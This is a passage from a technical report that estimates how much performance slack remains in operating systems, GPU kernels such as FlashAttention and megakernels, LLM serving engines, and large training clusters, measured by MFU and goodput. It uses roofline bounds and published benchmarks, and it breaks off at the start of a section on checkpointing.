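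*IX* (Belay and colleagues, 2014) protects the network code from the application but gives that code its own cores and network queues. It takes packets in small batches and finishes each batch before starting the next, which reduces switching and coordination between cores. Memcached, another in-memory data store, handled up to 3.6 times as many requests on IX as on Linux, and its slowest responses took less than half as long.

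Both results are far above the limit of 1.69 in the table for Redis. Making a program nine times faster requires removing 89% of its running time, and 41% is not nearly enough. But the workloads differ. Saving data to storage involves the file system as well as the network, so Linux can account for much more of the time in the Arrakis test than it did in Ren and colleagues' benchmark. IX also changed how the cores share the work, which reduces waiting as well as overhead. These speed-ups apply to heavily loaded data stores. Google's average program, where the operating-system kernel takes a fifth of the time, should not be expected to gain as much.

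Kernel bypass also has drawbacks. Programs that use it often check the device in a continuous loop instead of waiting for an interrupt, so a core stays fully busy even when no requests arrive. They also need their own replacement for Linux's network code, and different devices offer different functions. *The Demikernel Datapath OS Architecture for Microsecond-scale Datacenter Systems* (Zhang et al., 2021) addresses this problem with Demikernel, a set of libraries that gives programs the same interface on several kinds of bypass device. Demikernel adds nanoseconds of overhead per operation, and the paper reports that existing programs took little effort to adapt.

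Single-purpose systems go further and remove everything that one application does not need. *Unikraft* (Kuenzer et al., 2021) combined an application with the few operating-system components it uses into a single program of about one megabyte. Everything in it runs in the same mode and shares the same memory, so a system call can become an ordinary function call. Nginx, Redis and the database SQLite ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Unikraft than on Linux, with both systems running in virtual machines (simulated computers that run as programs on a real one). Other virtual machines on the same computer remain protected, but a bug in Redis could overwrite the network code in its own virtual machine.

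### Does the operating system's language matter?

The language an operating system is written in affects its speed much less than the contrast between Python and C might suggest. Cutler, Kaashoek and Morris (2018) tested this in *The Benefits and Costs of Writing a POSIX Kernel in a High-Level Language* by building Biscuit, an operating-system kernel written in Go that can run programs such as Nginx and Redis. Like C, Go compiles to machine code, but Go programs also manage memory automatically by periodically looking for data they no longer need.

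This and Go's other conveniences took up to 13% of the time Biscuit spent in the kernel. Cutler, Kaashoek and Morris also wrote some system calls and other basic operations almost identically in both languages, and the Go versions were 5 to 15% slower.

If a program spends a fifth of its time in the kernel, making the kernel 15% slower adds only 3% to the program's total running time. Linux is written mostly in C, so an AI that rewrote it in another language would gain speed only if the new code ran faster than compiled C. Most of the gains in Arrakis, IX and Unikraft came from doing fewer operations.

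### A language model without Linux

In November 2026 the programmer Alexey Fateev announced that he had deleted Linux and replaced it with a 24-kilobyte system that only runs a language model. He wrote the system, llm.asm, in assembly language, in which each line normally stands for one processor instruction. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba with about 600 million parameters. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI enthusiast deletes Linux for a 24KB pure assembly OS* that the system starts in 74 to 94 milliseconds and produces text up to 54% faster than Linux does with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models.

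The system can start all the processor's cores, display text and read a keyboard. TechRadar's *Developer 'deletes Linux' to make AI run up to 54% faster* lists what the system leaves out, including support for storage, networking and graphics processors. A separate boot program has to load the model into memory before llm.asm starts. The system's small size has little to do with its speed, because the processor reads about 614 megabytes of model weights for every token it generates.

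Fateev also ran his engine, the part that does the model's calculations, as an ordinary program on Linux. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the engine from the effect of removing Linux. On a 48-core AMD server processor with four threads, he reported:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Times faster than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp on Linux | 51.08 | – |
| Fateev's engine on Linux | 69.24 | 1.36 |
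| Fateev's engine without Linux | 78.89 | 1.14 |

The new engine was 36% faster than llama.cpp with Linux still in place, and removing Linux added another 14%. The gain from removing Linux ranged from 7 to 14%, depending on the number of threads. *Lokální AI bez OS na x86-64*, a short Czech notice on Root.cz, reported gains over llama.cpp of about 50% without Linux and 30% with it. The headline figure of 54% combines the two effects and is the most favourable result; with 16 threads the total gain was 31%. The four-thread comparison also compares the best run of llm.asm with the average of three llama.cpp runs.

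Even the 14% gain may not require removing Linux. Fateev attributes most of it to llm.asm's use of 2-megabyte memory pages instead of the normal 4-kilobyte ones. The processor goes through all the model's weights for every token, and the larger pages reduce the number they occupy from about 157,000, far more than the TLB can hold, to 307. Linux also supports 2-megabyte pages, but TechRadar points out that nobody had tested llama.cpp with them. One of the eleven slowdowns Ren and colleagues found came from a change that stopped Linux from using such pages automatically, which made large file reads up to 83% slower.

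Fateev did not remove Linux entirely, either, because the system ran in a virtual machine under KVM, which is part of Linux. A second test, on an older Intel processor, used similar software. The 54% figure therefore comes from comparing llm.asm in a virtual machine on top of Linux with llama.cpp running directly on Linux. Virtual machines usually slow memory access, because the processor has to translate each address twice, so llm.asm might run faster directly on the hardware. TechRadar found no published measurement of that.

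The speeds in the table also cover only the generation of an answer. A model must first process the prompt, and llama.cpp does this for many tokens at once while llm.asm takes them one at a time. With a 34-token prompt, llama.cpp processed up to 1,113 tokens a second and llm.asm up to 161. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 200, as when summarizing a long document, TechRadar cites an estimate of about 3.7 seconds for llama.cpp and about 14 for llm.asm, which runs without Linux. Almost all of the difference comes from the prompt, which would take llm.asm more than 12 seconds.

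A day after the announcement, Fateev published a follow-up that is better evidence of what an AI could do. He had Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 each write an engine for Qwen3-0.6B directly as hexadecimal machine code, without a compiler or an assembler. Both engines ran on ordinary Linux. Gemini's reportedly reached 188.93 tokens a second with 32 threads, which is 41% faster than llm.asm without Linux (133.75) and 82% faster than llama.cpp (103.82). Claude's reached 125.13, close to the speed of Fateev's own engine on Linux.

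The llama.cpp figure is identical to the one in Fateev's earlier tables, so he may have reused it instead of rerunning the test. If the result holds, most of the slack was in llama.cpp's code for generating tokens with this very small model, and an AI could remove it without changing the operating system. Larger models would probably gain less, because their speed depends even more on how fast the weights arrive from memory.

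llm.asm still had some room for improvement. At its fastest, it read its weights at about 87 billion bytes a second. That is 42% of the processor's maximum memory bandwidth, assuming the server had all its memory channels filled. TechRadar suspects that the cores lost much of the remaining time coordinating with each other.

Fateev's engine appears to produce correct results. Its output was identical for every number of threads and matched a reference version on all 64 tokens of a test. But all the speed figures are his own, and Gerke notes in *24 KB groß und extrem schnell* that it is unclear whether they carry over to other processors and larger models. In *アプリがすべて生成されるOS。AIはついにOSそのものを変えてしまった*, Shimizu (2026) tried a later system by Fateev in which a language model writes each application on request. He checked whether the applications worked but did not time them.

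## How close to the chip's limits does the code inside AI models run?

The speed of Fateev's llm.asm depended mainly on how fast an ordinary server processor could read the model's weights from memory. Large models normally run on graphics processors, which read memory and calculate much faster. Memory speed often limits these processors too, so an estimate of the slack in their code has to start by identifying whether memory speed or calculation speed is the limit.

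### The roofline model

Engineers usually work this out with a method from Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a 2008 paper. It needs two figures from the chip's data sheet and one from the program:

attainable rate = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. Operations per byte is the number of additions and multiplications the program does for each byte it reads. On a graph, the attainable rate rises in proportion to the operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat, which gives the roofline method its name. The line flattens where the operations per byte equal the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. A program to the left of that point is memory-bound, and a program to the right is compute-bound.

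*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a processor that does 1 trillion operations a second and reads 50 billion bytes a second, which puts its corner at 20 operations per byte. The corner is much higher for graphics processors. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) lists NVIDIA's H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which puts its corner at about 295. Figures in *PAPI* (2025) put the older A100's at about 161. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the H100 improved on the A100 more in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth, so more of a language model's work is now memory-bound.

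Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the task Leiserson used, takes 137 billion operations. In 16-bit numbers the two inputs and the result occupy about 101 million bytes, so if the chip moves each number only once, it does some 1,365 operations per byte. An H100 would need at least 139 microseconds for the arithmetic and only 30 for the memory traffic, so the multiplication is compute-bound. Good code gets close to the compute limit, with Shah and colleagues putting well-tuned matrix products at 80 to 90% of the H100's peak.

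If the second matrix is instead a single column of 4,096 numbers, the chip still has to read the whole first matrix but uses each number in it only once, which comes to one operation per byte. Reading takes 10 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and no rewrite of this particular calculation would change that.

A language model does both kinds of work. When it reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at the start, so it can process them together as a matrix. When it writes an answer, each token depends on the one before it, so for a single user it multiplies its weight matrices by one column at a time.

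### The shortest time per token

In September 2026, the AI company Cohere published a complete example, *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code*, which describes running a model with 30 billion weights. The model consists partly of many separate "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them, so each token uses about 3.3 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the chip reads 6.6 billion bytes of weights for every token. It also reads about 0.5 billion bytes of cache, the stored intermediate results for the roughly 8,000 tokens already in the conversation.

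shortest time per token = 7.1 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 2.1 milliseconds

One user on an H100 can therefore get at most about 470 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token would take less than a hundredth of a millisecond. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, produced 185 tokens a second, or 39% of the maximum, a slack of about 2.5. Cohere's own engine produced 292, a slack of 1.6.

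Batching changes the total output much more than either program does. With batching, the chip reads a weight once and uses it for several conversations. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 2.48 billion bytes of weights, which an H100 can read about 1,350 times a second. One user therefore gets at most about 1,350 tokens a second, but if 100 users share each pass, the total can approach 135,000. In principle the total keeps growing until nearly 300 users share a pass, when arithmetic becomes the limit.

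Companies that serve language models already batch heavily for this reason, so an advanced AI would not be the first to find a use for the arithmetic units that sit idle when a chip serves one user. Batching also doesn't make any one conversation faster, because generating each token still requires reading the weights from memory. It does let an AI developer run hundreds of copies of a model for little more than the cost of one.

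Long conversations limit the benefit, because each user has a separate cache that the chip can't reuse for anyone else. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) shows that without a shared cache, the operations per byte approach a fixed ceiling as the batch grows, and that this ceiling falls as conversations get longer. Not counting the arithmetic on the cache itself, the ceiling for Cohere's model at 8,000 tokens is around 13 operations per byte, far below the H100's 295. The H100 would also run out of memory, since the 30 billion weights fill 60 of its 80 gigabytes and leave room for about 40 such caches.

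*PAPI* finds the same split for OPT-30B, an older model, on an A100. When a batch has more than 32 requests, the multiplications by the weights become compute-bound, while the attention step, which reads the cache, stays memory-bound throughout. The requests use speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less compute guesses several tokens (here eight) and the large model checks them in one pass. A batch of 32 requests therefore contains 256 tokens, past the A100's corner at 161.

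Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches, because different tokens need different weights. When Cohere sent tokens to experts at random, its engine produced 291 tokens a second for one user and 553 in total for four, only 1.9 times as many.

### FlashAttention from version 2 to version 4

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the others. For each token, the model computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It multiplies all the queries by all the keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of every score and turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model uses these weights to average the values. So attention consists of two matrix products with a softmax between them.

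With 32,768 tokens, each of the model's attention heads (parallel copies of the step) has a table of scores with more than a billion entries, which takes up over two gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. A simple program writes this table to memory, reads it back for the softmax and writes the result to memory. This memory traffic slows an operation that should be compute-bound.

Tri Dao and his colleagues removed the traffic in 2022 with FlashAttention, a GPU kernel that works through the table in small blocks and never stores the whole of it. The difficulty was that softmax needs the largest score and the sum of each row, and the program knows neither until it has seen the entire row. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum. When a new block contains a larger score, it corrects what it has so far:

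new result = e^(old maximum − new maximum) × old result + contribution of the new block

The answer is the same as before apart from rounding. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) then changed how the GPU kernel divides its work. It also splits a single long sequence among the many small processors on the chip, so fewer are idle when a batch contains only a few long texts. But on the H100, it reached only 35% of the peak arithmetic rate. It used instructions meant for the A100 and mostly did one kind of work at a time.

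Version 3, by Shah and colleagues, overlaps different kinds of work. An H100 has separate units for matrix products, exponentials and moving data, which can all run at once. With 128 numbers in each query, attention does 512 matrix operations for every exponential, but the exponential unit is 256 times slower, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix products. Version 3 assigns some groups of threads to fetch data and has two other groups alternate, so that one computes its softmax while the other uses the matrix units. In one test, alternating this way raised the speed from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With all its changes, version 3 was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 and reached up to 740 trillion operations a second, or 75% of peak.

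NVIDIA's next data-centre chip, the B200, more than doubled the arithmetic peak to 2,250 trillion operations a second, but the speed of the exponential unit stayed the same. Version 3 does not run on the B200 because it relies on matrix instructions that the chip no longer supports. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) found that the matrix products and the exponentials for one block of 128 by 128 scores each take 1,024 clock cycles. If either unit waits for the other, the calculation slows down.

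Their main remedy was to compute some of the exponentials elsewhere. A power of two splits into a whole part and a fractional part:

2^x = 2^(whole part) × 2^(fractional part)

The chip can apply the whole part by changing a few bits of the number. For the fractional part, version 4 uses a short polynomial, which the general-purpose arithmetic units evaluate while the exponential unit works on other entries. It uses the polynomial for only 10 to 25% of entries, because doing more would use too many registers. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the exponential unit, but the program then rounds the result to 16 bits, which introduces an error more than 40 times larger than the polynomial's. The approximation therefore makes almost no difference. Version 4 also skips most corrections to the running result. It makes one only when the maximum has risen enough to change the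 scale by more than a factor of 256, and accounts for the rest at the end.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The small memory next to the arithmetic units limited the speed of this pass. Zadouri and colleagues calculated that each block needed 2,560 cycles of matrix products but 3,328 cycles of traffic through this memory, so the code could have reached only 77% of peak even if the two overlapped perfectly. In version 4, two neighbouring processors each load half of the shared data, which cuts the traffic to 2,688 cycles and raises the limit to 95%.

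Version 4 reached up to 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71% of the B200's peak. In the forward pass, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast.

FlashAttention-4 still had some slack. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over it across 24 test cases covering the forward and backward passes. The new code removes the repeated corrections to the running result. In the backward pass, it also moves the step that makes each row of weights add up to one out of the main loop. When every token attended to every other, the forward pass was 13% faster and the backward pass 10.4% faster. But when each token attended only to earlier ones, which is how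 most language models read a prompt, the forward pass was 1.5% slower. If attention took 30% of a model's running time (an invented figure), making it 7.3% faster would speed up the whole model by about 2%. FlashAttention-4 is a starting point for AI systems that write GPU kernels, such as the one in *AVO* (2026).

### One launch instead of a hundred

Generating text for a single user leaves more slack than attention over a long prompt. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues at Stanford's Hazy Research lab tested Llama-3.2-1B on an H100 and found that vLLM and SGLang, another common serving program, used at most half of the chip's memory bandwidth (*Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, 2025).

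The programs lost this time between operations. One pass through the model runs about a hundred GPU kernels, and each has to finish completely before the next can start. If a kernel has 512 pieces of work and the chip has 148 processors, 80 processors are idle in the last round. Starting a kernel also took about 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 with NVIDIA's method for replaying a recorded sequence of kernels. The new kernel then has to wait for its first weights to arrive.

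These delays matter because the model is so small. It has 16 layers with seven launches each, so even at an optimistic 5 microseconds lost per launch, the delays total 560 microseconds per token. Reading the weights takes about 740 microseconds, so the delays would cut the chip's speed from about 1,350 passes a second to about 770.

Spector and colleagues merged the whole pass into one GPU kernel, a "megakernel", which the program launches once per token. Each processor on the chip works through its own list of instructions, each of which does a task such as computing one part of a matrix product. A new instruction can start loading its weights while the previous one is still storing its results. Separate launches normally take care of freeing fast memory and making sure inputs are ready, so the team had to handle both another way. They divided each processor's fast memory into 13 pages of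 16 kilobytes, which an instruction releases as soon as it no longer needs them. They also added counters in main memory that let an instruction check whether its inputs are ready without waiting for unrelated work to finish.

The megakernel used 78% of the H100's bandwidth. It was almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and more than 1.5 times as fast as SGLang. Both systems were already optimized with the replay method and PyTorch's compiler.

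On a B200 the megakernel was further from the bound. The chip's bandwidth would allow about 3,000 passes a second, but the megakernel took 600 to 680 microseconds per pass, about half that speed. Waiting for weights took only 30 microseconds. Passing small intermediate results between processors took about 250, because each instruction has to wait for several memory accesses of around half a microsecond each. The roofline model leaves out such delays, so for a small model on a fast chip it overstates the slack that a program could remove. This may get worse with newer chips, because according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, while the delay before data arrives has not improved at all.

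A single user with a very small model is also the most favourable case for a megakernel. Cohere's engine is a better test, because it handles real requests and a larger model. For one user, it was 1.58 times as fast as vLLM. With eight users, each operation involved more work, so the gaps between operations mattered less and the engine was only 1.32 times as fast, or 1.14 times when tokens went to experts at random. In complete benchmark runs, which include reading the prompts, it generated 1.25 to 1.41 times as many tokens per second as vLLM. The engine handles at most eight requests at once, and it stops generating text whenever a new prompt arrives.

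Cohere's engine generates tokens faster than vLLM, but it took longer to finish a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench because it generated 4.9 million tokens to vLLM's 3.4 million. Cohere reports nearly identical accuracy on another test, SciCode, but gives no scores for LiveCodeBench. Rounding differences can change the text a model generates, so a fair comparison would need both speed and accuracy on the same problems.

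Like Schardl, Cohere's engineers had to look for the remaining slack by experiment. Running the same tasks in a different order made the engine up to 19% slower, and they can't fully explain why one order is faster than another. Placing each task on the processor that had produced its input should have reduced memory traffic, but it slowed the engine by 1 to 2%. On an earlier model, they gained about 10% in speed by trying hundreds of random schedules and keeping the best.

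### Each new chip brings new slack

vLLM did much worse against the megakernel on the B200, where the gap grew from almost 2.5 to more than 3.5 times. Together with the megakernel's own speeds, these ratios imply that vLLM produced roughly 420 tokens a second on both chips, even though the B200 has more than twice the bandwidth. Its slack on this small model rose from about 3 to about 7 without any change for the worse in the program.

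Repeated benchmarks on the same hardware show how quickly engineers remove such slack. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, companies submit their speeds on a fixed set of models about every six months. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that software changes alone made throughput per chip 2.77 times higher in six months for the model DeepSeek-R1 on NVIDIA's GB300 system. Switching to a newer chip apparently brought a smaller gain. The cloud company Lambda measured a gain of 1.29 times from replacing B200 chips with GB300s while keeping the software the same. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different models and Lambda estimated its B200 baseline by halving the result of a larger machine.

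MLPerf submissions can contain software built specially for the test, so the research firm SemiAnalysis started InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX, which tests publicly available software. It repeats the tests because "static benchmarks quickly become obsolete" (SemiAnalysis, *About InferenceX*). NVIDIA's accounts of its own results differ. Harris's *NVIDIA Blackwell Raises Bar in New InferenceMAX Benchmarks* claims that software cut the cost per token fivefold in two months on a B200 running gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Another version of NVIDIA's announcement says that software doubled performance. The two figures may be for different response speeds, since operators can raise total output by answering each user more slowly.

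All these gains start from a weak baseline. NVIDIA describes its early results for gpt-oss on the B200 as substantially lower than its later ones, and the GB300 had only just come out when engineers measured the first DeepSeek-R1 result. So the factor of 2.77 measures how unfinished the software was at launch, and is weak evidence of how much faster it could still get. The factor also covers the entire serving system, including how the work is divided among 72 chips. None of these benchmarks compares its result with an upper bound on performance.

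For an AI that can write GPU kernels, the delay between a chip's launch and efficient code for it matters more than the slack in mature code. FlashAttention-3 came out two years after the H100 launched. An AI that did the same work in days could let developers use each new chip fully from the start, but the gain would last only for the months human engineers would have needed to catch up.

### Fewer digits per number

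The bounds so far assume 16-bit numbers. If Cohere stored the weights in 8 bits and left the cache unchanged, the chip would read 3.8 billion bytes per token instead of 7.1 billion, and the bound would rise from about 470 to about 880 tokens a second. With 4-bit weights it would be around 1,560. Cohere's engine produces 292 tokens a second, so its slack is 1.6 against the 16-bit bound and more than 5 against the 4-bit one. An estimate of slack therefore means little without the precision it assumes.

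Lower precision also raises the arithmetic limit, since an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations a second. Shah and colleagues' 8-bit version of attention reached nearly 1,200 trillion operations a second, compared with 740 trillion in 16 bits. The 8-bit version reached about 60% of the higher peak, so it was faster but left more slack.

Using 8-bit numbers changes the answers, because each number can take only 256 values. Programs multiply the original numbers by a scale factor to fit them into that range, and if one is unusually large, the others lose most of their detail. Shah and colleagues used a separate scale factor for each block of numbers and spread out the unusually large values before rounding. In a test with such values, the error was 2.6 times smaller than with a single factor for the whole matrix. Both methods used 8-bit numbers, so the test doesn't show that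 either is as accurate as 16 bits.

The extra scale factors also take time to compute. *Attn-QAT* (2026) tested attention with 4-bit numbers on the B200, whose matrix units handle them four times as fast as 16-bit ones. By Zadouri and colleagues' count, this would cut the matrix products for one block from 1,024 cycles to 256, but the exponentials would still take 1,024. Using 4 bits throughout brought no speed-up, because computing the scale factors made the softmax take even longer. Only the product of queries and keys benefited from the lower precision. *Attn-QAT* predicts a speed-up of around 2 times on NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, which computes exponentials faster. The method also involves training the model to tolerate 4-bit numbers, so rewriting the GPU kernel alone may not give the same answers.

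### What remains, by operation

The last column of the table gives the slack that remains with the same method and precision. The attention figures are the best results the developers reported, so shorter texts and unusual shapes leave more slack. A whole training run also leaves more, because its chips have to wait for each other.

| Operation | Chip and code | Share of the bound | Remaining factor |
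|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix product, 16-bit | H100, well-tuned libraries (Shah and colleagues) | 80–90% of arithmetic peak | 1.1–1.25 |
| Attention over a long text, 16-bit | H100, FlashAttention-3 | 75% of arithmetic peak | 1.3 |
| Attention over a long text, 16-bit | B200, FlashAttention-4 (Zadouri and colleagues) | 71% of arithmetic peak | 1.4 |
| Attention over a long text, 8-bit | H100, FlashAttention-3 | about 60% of arithmetic peak | 1.7 |
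| Tokens for one user, Llama-3.2-1B | H100, megakernel (Spector and colleagues) | 78% of bandwidth | 1.3 |
| Tokens for one user, Llama-3.2-1B | H100, vLLM and SGLang | at most 50% of bandwidth | 2 or more |
| Tokens for one user, Llama-3.2-1B | B200, megakernel | about half of the bandwidth limit | 1.8–2.0 |
| Tokens for one user, North Mini Code | H100, megakernel (Cohere) | 62% of the bandwidth limit | 1.6 |
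| Tokens for one user, North Mini Code | H100, vLLM | 39% of the bandwidth limit | 2.5 |

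## How much computing time is lost across a whole AI cluster?

The measurements of FlashAttention and the megakernels come from single chips that had their work ready. A large model trains on thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips must repeatedly exchange results before they can continue. A chip running excellent code can still sit idle for much of a training run because another chip is slow, a server has crashed or the network is busy.

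### MFU and goodput

Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the usual measure of a training run's efficiency. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.) It compares the arithmetic a model needs with what the chips could do at their peak rate:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip)

Each token needs about six operations per weight in training and two when the model only generates text, according to the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure. Attention adds an amount that grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates a total of 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion weights trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. A chip with a peak of 2,500 trillion operations a second could therefore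 process at most about 43,000 tokens a second. If it processes 10,000, its MFU is 23%.

MFU suits training, which is mostly compute-bound. It is a poor measure when a chip is generating an answer for a single user, because memory bandwidth limits the speed and would keep MFU below 1% even with perfect code.

Goodput also covers the time when a run makes no progress at all. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, define it as the rate of effective training progress. If a system normally trains at a rate of X but spends 10% of its time recovering from failures, its goodput is 0.9X. As a share of time:

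goodput = time spent on useful training ÷ total time

Google applies the idea to all its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three shares:

ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it later saves, so work lost in a crash doesn't count. Program goodput is the time the job would take at the chips' peak arithmetic rate, divided by the time it actually takes, so it is close to MFU.

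### A worked example

These losses multiply because each one takes a share of what the others leave. No company seems to publish all the figures for a single system, so the example below combines several sources. Its MFU of 25.1% is the average that *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports for 608 training jobs run by an NVIDIA research group on H100s. If the chips' own code runs at 85% of peak, then communication, waiting and smaller inefficiencies must leave only 29.5% of that 85%.

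| Factor | Share kept | Basis | Speed-up if only this loss vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-level efficiency | 0.85 | Large matrix products on an H100 (Shah and colleagues) | 1.18 |
| Communication and waiting | 0.295 | What remains of the 25.1% (Pedersen and colleagues) | 3.4 |
| Time not lost to failures | 0.93 | Training of Gemini 2.5 (Jouppi and colleagues) | 1.08 |
| Chips in use | 0.95 | Google's scheduling goodput (Wongpanich and colleagues) | 1.05 |

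The product is 0.22, so the cluster would do about 4.5 times as much work if every loss were eliminated. For a job with an MFU of 40%, the factor would be 2.8.

Software could not recover all of this. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large matrix product continuously on an H100, the chip kept lowering its clock speed to limit power and heat. The clock averaged 1,352 million cycles a second, while the data-sheet peak is calculated at 1,830 million. At the lower speed, the chip can reach only 74% of its peak, which would reduce the factor of 4.5 to about 3.3. Shah and colleagues report a higher figure, 80 to 90%, presumably because short tests heat the chip less.

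### What companies have disclosed

Wongpanich and colleagues cite a utilisation of 72% for a language model with 500 billion weights on 1,024 TPUs. Most other figures are much lower. NVIDIA considers 35 to 50% healthy, but a review of its large internal clusters found that training averaged about 20% over two weeks. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their MFU.

The number of chips explains only part of the variation. In Pedersen and colleagues' sample, jobs averaged 35% on 1,024 GPUs, 12% on 1,536 and 24% on 2,944.

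The lowest figure is for xAI, which had around 500,000 GPUs. According to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, a person who saw an internal memo put the company's MFU at about 11%. A researcher at a rival laboratory called this appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%. The article attributes the low figure partly to quiet periods while researchers study their results, so the 11% may include time when no training was running.

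MFU can also be wrong. One of the most efficient-looking jobs in NVIDIA's fleet reported 54%, but its software calculated the figure as if the model's experts worked on longer lists of numbers than they did. The corrected figure was 18%. MFU also depends on which precision's peak rate is used in the calculation. During a run on 6,144 chips, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers only. The speed hardly changed, but the reported MFU rose because the chips' peak rate is lower in 16 bits. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out that a 4-bit run's MFU can exceed 100% if its developers divide by the 16-bit peak.

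### Chips that wait for other chips

A model that is too large for one chip has to be divided among several. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first group runs out of work before the last. Engineers call these gaps pipeline bubbles. They split each batch into smaller pieces so that several groups can work at once. With *p* groups and *m* pieces that all take equally long, each group works for *m* turns out of *m* + *p* − 1:

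idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four groups and twelve pieces, each group is idle 20% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 15 to 25% as a rule of thumb for four groups, but provides no measurements. Using more pieces reduces the idle time, but very small pieces make the matrix products less efficient.

Chips also wait for data from the network. When several copies of a model train on different texts, they have to combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step. According to the guide, communication overhead is roughly 10 to 15% on 64 GPUs, and scattering a job randomly across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because the network becomes congested. Placing the job's servers close together avoids this congestion without changing the training program.

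Software can hide much of the communication time by doing arithmetic while data is in transit. Google's engineers split large transfers, and the calculations that depend on them, into smaller pieces so that the chips could start on the first piece while the next was still arriving. This increased throughput by a factor of up to 1.38 and led to the 72% utilisation mentioned above.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a more elaborate version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts, with the experts spread across different chips. Each layer sends tokens to the chips that hold the right experts, performs two matrix products there and sends the results back. DeepSeek put all four stages into one GPU kernel and divided the experts into small groups. While a chip calculates with one group, it receives the tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. This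 was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions with separate kernels in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast when batches were small.

The network still has to be fast enough. For each token sent to an expert, DeepSeek's larger model does 6,144 operations per byte transferred. Communication can disappear behind the arithmetic only if

peak arithmetic rate ÷ network bandwidth ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

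An H100 running at its 8-bit peak of 1,978 trillion operations a second would need a connection of about 320 billion bytes a second. A slower connection makes the chip wait, however well DeepSeek schedules the work, and a faster one brings little benefit. DeepSeek also found that running the arithmetic units, memory and network at full load together makes the chip hit its power limit, which cancels part of the gain from keeping them all busy.

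Some chips, called stragglers, are slower than the rest, and every other chip in the job waits for them. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) used records of real training jobs to simulate how fast each would have run without stragglers. They affected 42.5% of the jobs and wasted 10.4% of all the GPU-hours, so removing them would give an average speed-up of about 1.12 times. In jobs that ran more than three times slower than they should have, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the delay. The suspected cause, according to the study, is faulty or badly configured servers. Software can find and exclude these servers but can't repair a faulty chip.

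Simple mistakes can waste more computing time than any of this. A robotics team at NVIDIA had left a debugging option switched on in its shared code. The option made the main processors exchange extra messages every time the GPUs communicated, so the GPUs had to wait. Removing it raised utilisation 2.5-fold on 256 H100s. An AI that checked every job for such mistakes could save a lot of computing time without writing faster GPU kernels.

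Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, creates a different kind of waiting, because chips can sit idle until the slowest attempts finish. When the AI company Reflection trained its own model, the median attempt at a task took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took over an hour (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In about a fifth of the training steps, at least one attempt had lasted more than six hours. Reflection therefore updates the model while attempts are still in progress, so a long attempt may begin with one version of the weights and finish with another. On average, the training data came from a model five versions old. This keeps the chips busy, but it changes the calculation, so it isn't strictly a faster way to get the same result.

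### Failures and restarts

The more chips a job uses, the more often one of them fails. To avoid starting again from the beginning, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data it needs to resume. *LayerCheck* (2026) measures the cost with a version of goodput:

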